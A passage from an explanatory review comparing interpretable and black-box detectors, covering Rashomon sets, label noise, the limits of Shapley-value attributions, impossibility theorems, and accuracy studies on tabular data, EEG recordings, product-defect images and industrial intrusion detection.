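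Real simple models are not random samples, so Semenova and colleagues also prove a result under two other assumptions: every good complex model has a simple model with similar outputs, and a small change in a model's outputs changes its measured error only slightly. Under these assumptions, a Rashomon set with room for, say, ten well-separated clusters of models contains at least ten simple ones.

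The argument relies heavily on the closeness assumption. If a simple model is close enough to the best complex one, it will be nearly as accurate even if there are few other good models. A large Rashomon set helps because the simple model can then be further away and still count as good. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check on real data, so they suggest comparing very different kinds of model. If several perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is worth searching for an interpretable model.

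For rare conditions, the argument also depends on how the developer measures error. In the network with 100 attacks per million events, a detector that never raised an alarm would be wrong on only 0.01% of events, so it would belong to any Rashomon set with a margin of 0.01 percentage points or more. Such a set would contain plenty of simple models, but many of them would be useless. Simple models in the set help the developer only if the error measure gives enough weight to missed attacks.

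### Why noise favours simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that real datasets often have large Rashomon sets because their labels are noisy, meaning that cases with the same measurements can have different labels. For example, one of two pumps with identical readings may fail while the other keeps running, or a clerk may record one pump's outcome wrongly.

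Their argument starts from the fact that noise makes a model's measured error more variable. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of cases, and someone then flips 20% of the labels at random. The model now disagrees with the label on 23% of cases: the 4% where it was wrong and the label stayed the same, plus the 19% where it was right and the label flipped. For an error rate of q, the variance of the error on a single case is q(1 − q), so it rises from about 0.05 to about 0.18.

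Higher variance makes luck more important in training, so the chosen model tends to do worse on new cases than on past ones. Semenova and colleagues derive an upper limit on this gap, which includes a term that grows with the square root of the variance and nearly doubles in the example.

A careful developer will notice the gap when testing the model on cases held back from training, and will try a simpler class of models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this process on four real datasets by flipping labels at random and using held-back cases to choose the depth of a decision tree. The more labels they flipped, the shallower the best tree became.

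Finally, good models make up a larger share of a simpler class, because adding complexity to a class creates many more bad models than good ones. Semenova and colleagues found this pattern in decision trees and linear models across 19 datasets, and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions about the features and the accuracy of each branch. The larger share may let the developer find an even simpler model that performs well.

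The Rashomon ratio compares each model with the best in its own class, so a high ratio among simple models does not show that they match complex ones. The theory helps to explain why simple models often do well and suggests where to look for them, but a developer still has to compare them with complex models on held-back cases. Semenova and colleagues say that experiments, more than theorems, support the link between noise and large Rashomon sets. The pressure to simplify also weakens as data grows, because the gap between accuracy on past cases and accuracy on new ones shrinks.

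The effect of noise depends on its source. If pumps with identical readings have different outcomes, no model using only those readings can predict them perfectly, and a simple model may get as close as any. If the noise comes from bad labels, it can hide real differences between models. With 20% of labels flipped, true error rates of 5% and 2% are measured as 23% and 21.2%, which shrinks a three-point difference to 1.8 points. A developer who considers models within two points of each other equally good would accept the worse one, although it makes two and a half times as many real errors.

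### Images, recordings and other raw signals

The argument from noise is weakest for detectors that work on raw images and signals. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language processing, and attributes this to the lack of noise in those problems, since whether a given picture contains a chair does not vary. By contrast, the records Rudin used to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York were very noisy, some of them dating from the 1880s, and complex methods did no better than logistic regression.

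On this view, a simple model is poorly suited to detecting weapons in scanned bags, because a weapon either is in the bag or is not. It is better suited to predicting whether a pump will fail next month. Seizure detection has features of both tasks, because the patient either is or is not having a seizure, but specialists may disagree about how to label the recording.

Lack of noise does not guarantee a trade-off, however. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) cites MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that has very little label noise, yet almost any method does well on it. A trade-off appears when a complicated function determines the correct labels without noise.

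A post-hoc explanation can be a simple model trained to imitate a black box. It learns from the black box's outputs, which are noise-free labels from a complicated function. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* therefore predicts that the imitation will lose accuracy, even where a simple model trained on the real, noisy labels would not. A developer could have a simple model that detects failing pumps as well as the black box does, but none that accurately describes the black box.

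Raw signals create another problem because individual measurements mean nothing to a reader. A rule about the brightness of pixel 4,017 would be short but not help a security officer. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) limits the strongest claim of equal accuracy to structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of previous faults. For images, Rudin favours neural networks with an added layer that compares parts of a new image with typical parts of training images. To classify a bird, such a network adds up how closely the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples from each species. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the original networks without the added layer.

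The comparisons are faithful because the network uses them to reach its answer. But it also learns its own measure of similarity, so a person may not be able to tell why it scores two patches as similar. Such a network is more interpretable than an ordinary one, but much less interpretable than a short rule list.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

If an interpretable model can be just as accurate, there is little reason to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin goes further, arguing that the added explanation can do harm. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be an equivalent model, and people could use it instead. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the reader does not know which cases are misdescribed.

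An explanation can give the same answers as a model for different reasons, so agreement between them is not enough either. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists approximated the score with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

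Like Ghassemi and colleagues, Rudin objects that heat maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. For a photograph of a dog, the heat map for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute".

Black boxes also create practical problems. A person who knows something the model does not, such as that a machine was serviced this morning, has to guess whether the black box already accounts for it. If something goes wrong, the developer has to troubleshoot both the black box and the model that explains it. An interpretable model makes it easier to correct the data, which can improve accuracy. In the New York project, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but engineers who could read the models found errors in the data, and fixing them led to much larger gains.

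Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Article 13 of the AI Act contains neither requirement. The weaker one would take little work to meet, and it would give a hospital some evidence on whether it has to accept a black box.

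Several replies defend explanations of black boxes. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that some organisations already depend on old or inaccessible systems that can only be explained post hoc. This is a fair point about existing detectors, but not a reason to build new ones with the same limitation.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that imperfect explanations can still produce knowledge. Science often relies on simplified models, and an interpretable model is also a simplification of the world. Oh's main example is a study of pancreatic tissue in which explanations of a neural network drew attention to fat cells near clusters of insulin-producing cells. The researchers then measured the distances and found that fat cells were significantly closer to these clusters in people with type 2 diabetes.

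The explanation was useful in that study because the researchers tested the idea it gave them. A developer looking for faults in a detector can do the same, but a nurse responding to an alarm usually cannot. The comparison with interpretable models also leaves out part of Rudin's point, which is that even when an interpretable detector is wrong about the patient, its reader can see the real reason it raised the alarm. Oh accepts that the proposal does not yet include a way to measure whether an explanation is close enough to the truth.

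*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tries to measure how much information explanations convey. It built a predictor from SHAP explanations of a black box. The predictor had an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.917 for the black box and 0.900 for an interpretable model. The paper concludes that a black box with explanations keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of what the interpretable model would have shown. However, the paper acknowledges that a predictor can score well even if the explanations it uses are unfaithful to how the black box works. The AUC of 0.895 therefore shows only that the explanations contain information about the condition.

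*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) questions whether explanations are needed at all. It argues that astronomers can trust an opaque method for reconstructing images where other methods provide independent checks on the results. This resembles London's argument about aspirin but gives a clearer condition for trust. Detectors often meet that condition for alarms but not for missed cases, because an engineer who opens up a machine after an alarm checks the detector's answer, but few engineers open up machines that have not raised one.

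### Two alarms with the same attribution

Rudin's objection that an explanation may be wrong 10% of the time applies to explanations that imitate a black box, but not in the same way to an attribution, which can be an exact calculation about one output. Even an exact attribution may not answer the reader's question.

The Shapley values that SHAP calculates depend on a baseline, which is a set of ordinary readings to compare the alarm with. For a detector with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

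φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S of features that does not include i, and |S| is the number of features in the group. The term v(S) is the detector's output when the features in S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values.

The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the output when that feature's reading switches from its baseline value to its actual value. The average is taken over every possible order of switching the readings one at a time, starting with all of them at baseline.

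Suppose two detectors monitor a machine's vibration and temperature. One raises an alarm only if both readings are abnormal, and the other raises an alarm if either is. An output of 1 means an alarm.

| Vibration | Temperature | Alarm if both are abnormal | Alarm if either is abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0 | 0 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 0 | 1 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 0 | 1 |
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 1 | 1 |

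Both readings are now abnormal, so both detectors raise an alarm. In the baseline both are normal, and there are only two orders in which to switch them to abnormal. In the detector that needs both, switching vibration adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. In the detector that needs either, it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Vibration therefore averages 0.5 in both detectors, and so does temperature, because the two readings play the same role.

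The engineer therefore sees the same attribution for both alarms. But if the engineer fixes the cause of the abnormal vibration reading while the temperature reading stays abnormal, the first detector's alarm stops and the second's continues. The attribution is calculated correctly, but the Shapley value averages the effect of vibration when temperature is normal with its effect when temperature is abnormal, and the engineer needs to know only the effect when temperature is abnormal. That effect is 1 for the first detector, which needs both readings to be abnormal, and 0 for the second, which needs only one.

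The engineer could get the answer by running the detector again with vibration set to normal. An interpretable detector wouldn't require this extra run, because its rule contains the word "both" or "either".

The computation needed for exact Shapley values also grows quickly, because the number of groups doubles with each feature. With 30 features there are more than a billion combinations of actual and baseline values. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that the calculation can be hard even for logistic regression. Software often estimates the values from a sample of combinations, which adds error that the two-sensor example does not have.

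### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the difficulty in the two-sensor example is general. Its theorems cover every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the detector's output for the case being explained and its average output over the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the detector's output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two widely used methods, have both properties.

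A detector that uses only temperature shows the reason for the difficulty. Suppose its score is 0.8 at the current reading of 90 degrees and averages 0.3 over the baseline. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, 0.5. Because the attribution depends only on the scores at 90 degrees and at the baseline temperatures, it is 0.5 whether the score rises, falls or stays flat as the temperature moves slightly away from 90.

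The theorems assume that the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about, which is nearly always true when the baseline consists of the training data. They also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

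Bilodeau and colleagues show that, under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the current reading and any attribution value, some model has both. A user who sees only the attribution therefore cannot tell how the model behaves near that reading.

They express the consequence in terms of a test. Suppose a user looks at the attribution and judges whether the detector responds to small changes in a feature. Sensitivity is the chance that the user is right in the worst case among models that do respond, and specificity is the same among models that do not. For any way of reading the attribution,

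sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on each, which also adds up to 1. So no reading of the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing.

A positive attribution therefore does not imply that raising the feature would raise the score, and an attribution of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect, though both inferences are common. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer drug trials that inferred from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The rules may have had no effect, but the Shapley values alone could not show it.

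The theorems concern guarantees across a class of models, and a hospital's particular detector may behave better than the worst model in its class. Someone who knew more about that detector, for example that its score never falls as temperature rises, could draw conclusions that the attribution alone does not support. But the failures also occur in models that were not contrived to produce them. For a family of very simple curves, Bilodeau and colleagues find that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. In their experiments on trained neural networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were mostly close to guessing.

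Interpretable models have the same problem if their users see only the attributions. In an additive model, the score is a sum of one curve per feature, but users can infer as little about nearby temperatures from the temperature attribution as they can in the example. The additive model's advantage is that its owner can also show them the curve.

### Why retraining can change the explanation

A different theorem concerns detectors whose features vary together, as vibration and temperature often do. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that for such detectors, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" has a different meaning here, namely that the ranking orders every pair of features. The paper checks its proof with the proof assistant Lean.

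If vibration and temperature readings almost always rise and fall together, one accurate model may rely mostly on vibration and another mostly on temperature. A faithful ranking has to put vibration first for one model and temperature first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked.

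When a supplier retrains a detector on a few more months of data during routine software maintenance, its accuracy could stay the same while its explanation for an identical alarm changes from "mainly vibration" to "mainly temperature". Even if both explanations were faithful, neither would give an engineer a good reason to inspect one part of the machine before another.

The theorem relies on the existence of several good models, which also makes accurate interpretable models likely. It therefore affects interpretable models too. Two short rule lists can be equally accurate and give different reasons for the same alarm. Rudin considers this variety useful because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But if experts choose a model for that reason, its plausibility is weak evidence that it identifies the cause of the fault.

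### Questions that direct testing can answer

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend investigating black boxes by stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. Oh similarly concludes from their work that methods designed for a specific task can succeed where general-purpose ones fail.

Some questions need very little testing. One run of the detector shows whether the alarm would stop if vibration returned to a particular normal value. For very small changes to a reading, the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as the reading changes, is enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it correctly separates models that respond to tiny changes from those that do not. It is no guide to larger changes, such as when a repair brings a reading back to normal.

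Whether a feature has any effect across a range of values is a harder question, since the detector might respond only in a small part of the range. Testing can still answer it if there is a known limit, L, on how fast the score can change. The tester tries n random values of the feature within a distance δ of a starting point and reports an effect if any of them moves the score by more than ε. This method never reports an effect for a feature that the detector ignores. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the feature does have an effect of the size in question, the chance of finding it is

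1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 runs give a 90% chance. The number of runs needed grows very quickly when the question is about several features together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that checking whether an X-ray detector responds to a ten-pixel watermark would take about 20,000 runs for a chance of more than 90%. A developer or an auditor with access to the model can manage that many, but a hospital may not be able to if the supplier restricts access.

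Even an exhaustive test shows only how the detector behaves. In the two-sensor example, one detector sounds an alarm when either reading is abnormal. If both are abnormal, setting just vibration or just temperature to normal does not stop the alarm. But if a worn bearing is causing both the vibration and the heat, replacing the bearing would return both readings to normal and stop the alarm. To predict that, the engineer has to know how the machine works.

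## Accuracy of interpretable and black-box detectors on the same data

In theory, an interpretable detector can be more or less accurate than a black box, so a developer has to train both on the same data and compare them on held-out cases. Researchers have done this many times with tabular data, and less often with recordings and images. The gaps they report are mostly small, but a small gap in AUC can mean hundreds of extra false alarms, and the design of some comparisons favours the interpretable model.

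### Additive models for tables of measurements

Most recent comparisons on tabular data use additive models as the interpretable detectors. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes how these models replace each feature's weight in logistic regression with a smooth curve learned from the data, then add up the curves' values. In a machine-fault detector, the temperature curve might be flat between 40 and 80 degrees and rise on both sides, because a machine that runs cold may also be failing. An engineer can read from the curve how much any given temperature adds to the score.

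*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reports average AUCs over eight public datasets, on subjects such as spam, diabetes and wine quality. The averages were 0.917 for black boxes, 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear model. The additive model, which uses curves instead of fixed weights, therefore closed half the gap between the linear model and the black boxes.

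The other half is probably less than a developer would give up. The 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines), and a developer would use whichever did best on the task. Positive cases made up between 14% and 44% of each dataset, so the results are weak evidence about conditions as rare as network attacks.

The paper attributes the remaining gap to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Additive models can handle some interactions. For example, a detector can give one point each for abnormal vibration and abnormal temperature, then raise an alarm at two points if both are required or at one point if either is enough.

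An additive model cannot fully separate failing machines from healthy ones when the sign of failure is a mismatch between two measurements. Suppose a healthy pump runs hot at high speed and cool at low speed, and a failing one runs hot at low speed or cool at high speed. The detector has to score both faulty combinations above the threshold and both healthy ones below it. In an additive model, the two faulty scores add up to the same total as the two healthy ones, because each total contains the values for hot, cool, fast and slow exactly once. The faulty scores therefore cannot both be above the threshold while the healthy ones are both below it.

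Generalised additive models can capture interactions between features by adding a surface for each pair, which a person can read as a coloured chart. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a model of this kind on a benchmark of 300 tabular datasets. It ranked in the top third of about 30 methods and performed comparably to the leading black boxes. Versions without pairs did less well, and adding groups of three features brought no significant improvement in early experiments.

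This is good evidence that detectors seldom need complicated interactions, but weaker evidence about the accuracy of readable detectors. The model includes a surface for every pair of features, so with 30 features it would have 30 curves and 435 surfaces, and few engineers would read them all. Ranks also do not show how much the detectors differ in accuracy.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also summarise a smaller benchmark by Kruschel and colleagues, which compared seven additive models with five black boxes, and with linear models and decision trees, on 20 datasets. The additive models were competitive with the black boxes. Kruschel and colleagues rated interpretability by six properties of the models, such as smoothness and sparsity, rather than by whether people could read them.

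*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by Hand, then more than 15 years old, that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The results on the eight datasets above fit that pattern if predictive power means AUC above chance. The linear model's AUC is 0.383 above chance, which is 92% of the black boxes' 0.417.

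Additive models become harder to read when a detector must distinguish between several faults. The model then needs a separate curve for each pair of feature and fault, and the fault probabilities must sum to 1. The vibration curve for "bearing fault" may rise while the probability of a bearing fault falls, because the curve for "misalignment" rises faster. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* calls interpretability a challenge in such tasks even for relatively simple models.

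A clear curve is also of little use to a reader who does not understand the feature. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) measured how preferring features that people understand affects accuracy. They collected ratings from 54 people for two datasets, one on customers leaving a phone company and one on physical signs of smoking. From the ten most predictive features in each dataset, they kept the five that people found easiest to understand, and compared a model using these with one using the five most predictive. Choosing the easier features changed accuracy on test cases by between −1.5 and +0.2 percentage points. Since both models had only five features, the experiment does not show how much accuracy either lost by ignoring the rest.

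### What a small gap means at a threshold

An AUC gap of 0.017 is hard to judge until someone converts it into errors. As a hypothetical illustration, suppose a hospital screens 10,000 recordings, of which 100 contain a seizure. Suppose also that each detector's scores form two bell curves with the same spread, one for seizures and one for normal recordings. If the peaks are d standard deviations apart, then

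AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The AUC therefore determines d, and d determines how many false alarms the hospital must accept for any number of misses. The table shows what happens if the hospital sets each detector's threshold to catch 90 of the 100 seizures, and what happens if it sets the threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of normal recordings, which is 495.

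| Detector | AUC | False alarms if it catches 90 seizures | Seizures missed if it raises 495 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 | about 2,470 | 38 |
| Additive model | 0.900 | about 2,950 | 43 |
| Linear model | 0.883 | about 3,410 | 48 |

With the additive model instead of the black box, the hospital would either get about 480 more false alarms or miss five more seizures. Checking the extra false alarms would take 40 hours at five minutes each. Whether that is too much extra work depends on how much time the readable curves save on the other 2,500 alarms.

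Assuming the bell curves, the black box would flag about 25% of normal recordings to catch 90% of seizures. This estimate is realistic, since the winner of the contest to detect early cancer in the gullet had a similar AUC and flagged about 27% of normal images at the same detection rate.

Real detectors can also have similar overall scores but differ at the threshold that matters. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared two interpretable and two black-box types of model on two public-policy tasks. One was to find Portuguese pupils at risk of failing, and the other was to estimate house values in King County, Washington, so that tax assessors could decide which homes to inspect. The two groups performed similarly on general measures such as overall accuracy, but the black boxes had higher precision among the 25% of cases with the highest scores.

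A school that can afford to tutor a quarter of its pupils should use the second measure. Similarly, a security team with a fixed number of analysts should compare detectors at the number of alarms those analysts can handle.

### Prototype networks for brain recordings

Additive models do not suit raw signals because the individual measurements mean nothing to a reader. Prototype networks, which Rudin favours for images, instead compare a new case with stored examples. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for intensive care, where staff use electrodes on the scalp (EEG) to monitor patients' brain activity for seizures and other harmful patterns.

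The network converts a 50-second recording into 1,275 numbers, which define a direction in a space with 1,275 dimensions. It measures the angle between this direction and the direction of each prototype, which is a real recording that at least 20 experts labelled. A smaller angle means a higher similarity. The network multiplies each similarity by a weight that links the prototype to a type of brain activity, and adds up the products to get a score for each type.

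An example from the system's screen lists three prototypes with their similarities (0.911, 0.900 and 0.760), weights (0.430, 0.371 and 0.548) and contributions (0.392, 0.334 and 0.417). The least similar of the three recordings contributes the most, so a nurse who looked only at the closest match would misjudge the reason for the output.

Barnett and colleagues trained and tested the network on 50,697 recordings from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital and compared it with SPaRCNet, the leading black box for the same task. The table gives AUC and average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve).

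| Type of activity | AUC, prototype network | AUC, black box | Average precision, prototype network | Average precision, black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Periodic discharges, one side | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Periodic discharges, both sides | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Rhythmic slow waves, one side | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Rhythmic slow waves, both sides | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
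| Other | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The prototype network equals or beats the black box in every row. For seizures, the AUC is 0.87 but the average precision is only 0.25, so most seizure alarms would be false at many thresholds. Both models have this problem, and the difference between them is small in comparison.

The prototype network's layers that convert a recording into numbers started from the weights of SPaRCNet, the black box, and were then trained further, so the interpretable model benefited from everything the black box had learned. The comparison therefore does not show that a developer could have built the prototype network without the black box. Barnett and colleagues' result does mean that a supplier who already has an accurate black box may be able to turn it into an interpretable detector without losing accuracy.

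The labels also limit how much any model could gain from complexity. Pairs of experts agreed on only 52% of recordings on average, so Barnett and colleagues used the majority vote as the correct answer. According to the theory, this kind of noise favours simpler models.

On 1,500 recordings from 327 patients at a second hospital, the prototype network's average AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.85 and its average precision from 0.74 to 0.61. Different experts had labelled these recordings, and 60% of the recordings were in the "other" group, compared with 22% at the first hospital. The fall in AUC is larger than any AUC gap in the table. A hospital choosing a detector would learn more from testing either model on its own patients than from the published difference between them.

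A later network from an overlapping team, described by Tang, Donnelly and colleagues in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, detects epileptiform discharges, the brief spikes between seizures that help doctors diagnose epilepsy. It compares each new recording with all 12,411 in the training data rather than with a small set of prototypes, finds the ten most similar, and averages the share of experts who saw a discharge in each of those ten.

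Tang and colleagues also made the similarity measure, usually the hardest part of such networks to interpret, easier to understand. Their model combines a learned measure with three familiar ones (the range, variance and frequencies of the signal at each position on the scalp) and shows how much weight it gives each position.

On 1,937 test recordings, this model had an AUC of 0.876 and an accuracy of 81.2%, against 0.844 and 77.1% for the black box SpikeNet. But it too started from SpikeNet's trained layers, and Tang and colleagues then trained it further on their own recordings. The SpikeNet figures are for the model as another research group supplied it, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

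Tang and colleagues provide a fairer test by removing parts of their own model. Its AUC was 0.885 without the position weights and the three familiar measures, so including them lowered the AUC by about 0.009. Accuracy hardly changed. Both versions had the same data and starting point, so this is a better estimate of the performance lost to interpretability than the comparison with SpikeNet. The estimate is only partial because the reduced version still reaches its answer by comparing recordings.

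Rudin, who calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, co-wrote both EEG papers. Her involvement is a reason to want a comparison from a group with no stake in the answer, with both models trained from scratch and tuned with equal effort, but it is not a reason to reject the papers' results. The second team's publication of the 0.885 figure also counts in its favour. Researchers who introduce a new black box have the opposite incentive, since a poorly tuned decision tree is easy to outperform.

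### Concept bottlenecks for product defects

When people can name the signs that matter in an image, a detector can use a concept bottleneck, which estimates whether each sign on a fixed list is present and then decides using only those estimates. Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, used this design to find defects in manufactured goods and other products. For hazelnuts, the signs include "hole", "dark interior" and "visible ink". The detector multiplies its estimate for each sign by a weight and adds up the results, so an inspector can see how much "hole" contributed to an alarm.

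The inspector can also correct a wrong estimate and let the detector decide again. When Stropeni and colleagues simulated such corrections, detection improved for most products and became nearly perfect for many of them once more than half of the signs were right. Detection got worse for transistors and toothbrushes, which had few signs on their lists.

The signs' names only approximately describe what the detector measures. It passes on a number for each sign rather than a yes or no, and training adjusts that number both to match the name and to help find defects, so the number for "hole" may also carry information about something else. On MVTec AD, a standard collection of product images, the detector's average AUC was 0.86 for recognising the signs and 0.97 for recognising defects.

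On that collection, PatchCore, an unsupervised anomaly detector, scored 0.99. The concept bottleneck scored higher on two other collections, with 0.94 against 0.93 on VisA and 0.94 against 0.90 on Real-IAD. The detectors differed in training data as well as interpretability, because the concept bottleneck was trained on labelled defects and PatchCore only on normal products.

The paper's only black-box baseline trained on all the same labelled defects was a UNet, an image network that scored 0.65. Every detector in the paper that trained without real defects scored higher, so beating the UNet proves very little. A better comparison would have been the interpretable detector's own network without the list of signs, trained on the same labels and tuned just as carefully.

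Comparing the detector's branches gives a clearer idea of how much accuracy is lost to interpretability. Besides the concept branch, the detector has a visual branch that learns what normal products look like and marks unusual areas on the image. The detector raises an alarm if either branch does. Stropeni and colleagues measured the AUC of each branch and of both together, with different numbers of real defects in the training data. Where they had few or no real defects, they added artificial ones made with an image generator.

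| Real defects in training | Concept branch | Visual branch | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| About five per product | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| All available | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With no real defects, the visual branch alone was more accurate than the full detector by 0.09, the largest loss of accuracy from interpretability in any of these studies. The loss was partly deliberate, because Stropeni and colleagues preferred a detector whose alarms mostly come with named reasons. They found that other ways of combining the branches gave a higher AUC but agreed less often with the concept branch. The gap disappeared when all the real defects were available.

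### What labels buy and what they miss

The concept branch's rise from 0.77 to 0.97 shows how much a supervised detector can gain from labelled examples of real faults. To get this result, a factory has to collect and label defective products, which may be scarce. A concept bottleneck also needs a label for every sign in every image. Stropeni and colleagues generated these labels with an AI model that reads images and text, and the labels were 91.3% accurate on 400 images that people had checked.

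Labels do not protect against faults that nobody has labelled. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) measured this for three supervised detectors of attacks on industrial control systems. Published tests of such detectors often report detection rates above 99%, but they usually split one dataset at random, so the same types of attack appear in both training and testing.

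Kus and colleagues used data from a gas pipeline with a pump, a valve and a pressure sensor. About 22% of the 274,628 network messages belonged to attacks, of 35 types in seven categories. The researchers left one category at a time out of the training data and tested whether the detectors could find it.

A random forest, which combines many decision trees, caught 97.8% of messages that tampered with the system's settings when its training data included that category, but only 2.2% when it didn't. A neural network's detection rate for commands that maliciously switched devices to a different state fell from 90.3% to 6.3% when that category was left out of training. Precision changed very little, so an operator who checked only whether alarms were correct would not have noticed the drop in detection.

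The results varied by attack. The random forest and the neural network still caught almost all the messages that misused the system's function codes, despite never having trained on any. The third detector, a support vector machine, caught only 54% of these messages, but it did 8 to 20 percentage points better than the other two on the three categories where they did worst. Kus and colleagues suggest that detectors that model known attacks very accurately tend to be worse at recognising different ones.

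One group of three attacks reports false pressure readings. Two of them send impossible values, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, while the third sends values that are mostly within the normal range, such as 7.52. When Kus and colleagues left each attack out of training in turn, the detectors still recognised the impossible values but missed many of the plausible ones.

These drops are far larger than any gap between interpretable and black-box models, and they would not show up in the comparisons earlier in this section, which also test mainly on the kinds of case that appeared in training. A pipeline operator would therefore gain more from better coverage of attack types than from choosing the model with the slightly higher AUC. Switching to an unsupervised detector also has drawbacks, since Kus and colleagues cite evidence that detectors trained only on normal traffic generally catch fewer attacks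 and raise more false alarms.

Interpretable models may cope better with some unfamiliar data. On 40 regression datasets, Dimitriadis and colleagues removed a region of cases from the training data and tested on it. They chose the regions with a search designed to make the test hard. Their additive model lost significantly less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading black box.

In that test, the relationship between features and answers stayed the same inside the missing region, so a smooth curve had a good chance of predicting correctly there. A new type of attack can make a previously harmless reading dangerous, and a smooth curve would then be as wrong as any other model. Kus and colleagues did not test an additive model, but there is little reason to expect one would have caught the plausible pressure readings.

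Interpretability could have made the weakness easier to find. If an additive detector's pressure curve were flat across the normal range, an engineer could see before any attack that a false reading of 7.52 would add nothing to the score. With a black-box detector, someone would have to think of that attack and test it.

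## Tests of whether explanations find the true cause of an alarm

The impossibility theorems rule out guarantees about what an attribution shows, but a method without a guarantee can still be right most of the time. To measure how often it is right, researchers use cases whose cause they know. They tamper with one valve in a water plant, or ask radiologists to outline the diseased part of an X-ray, and then check whether the explanation points to that valve or that part. A failure can come from the explanation method or from the detector, so a failed test alone doesn't show which one is wrong.

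### Faithful explanations and correct ones

An explanation is faithful if it shows what the detector used, and correct if it points to what is actually wrong. A faithful explanation will be incorrect when the detector relies on the wrong feature. Suppose a company trains a weapon detector on scans in which its staff put every test gun in a grey tray, and the detector learns to recognise trays. A faithful heat map of an alarm would highlight the tray, so it would fail a comparison with an outline of the gun even though the explanation method worked perfectly.

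An explanation method can also match the outline without revealing anything about the detector. This would happen if it highlighted anything gun-shaped, whichever detector it was supposed to explain. If the company chose its explanation method by how well it matched the outline, it would replace the heat map that exposed the problem with one that hid it.

Correctness and faithfulness therefore need separate tests. Researchers test correctness by comparing the explanation with the known cause of the alarm. To test faithfulness, they remove the evidence identified in the explanation, run the detector again and check whether the score falls.

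| | Explanation points to the true cause | Explanation points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the named evidence lowers the score | The detector uses the right evidence | The detector uses the wrong evidence, and the explanation exposes it |
| Removing it changes little | The explanation is right about the world but not about the detector | The explanation is wrong about both |

The bottom row has exceptions, because removing one of two sufficient reasons for an alarm leaves the score unchanged.

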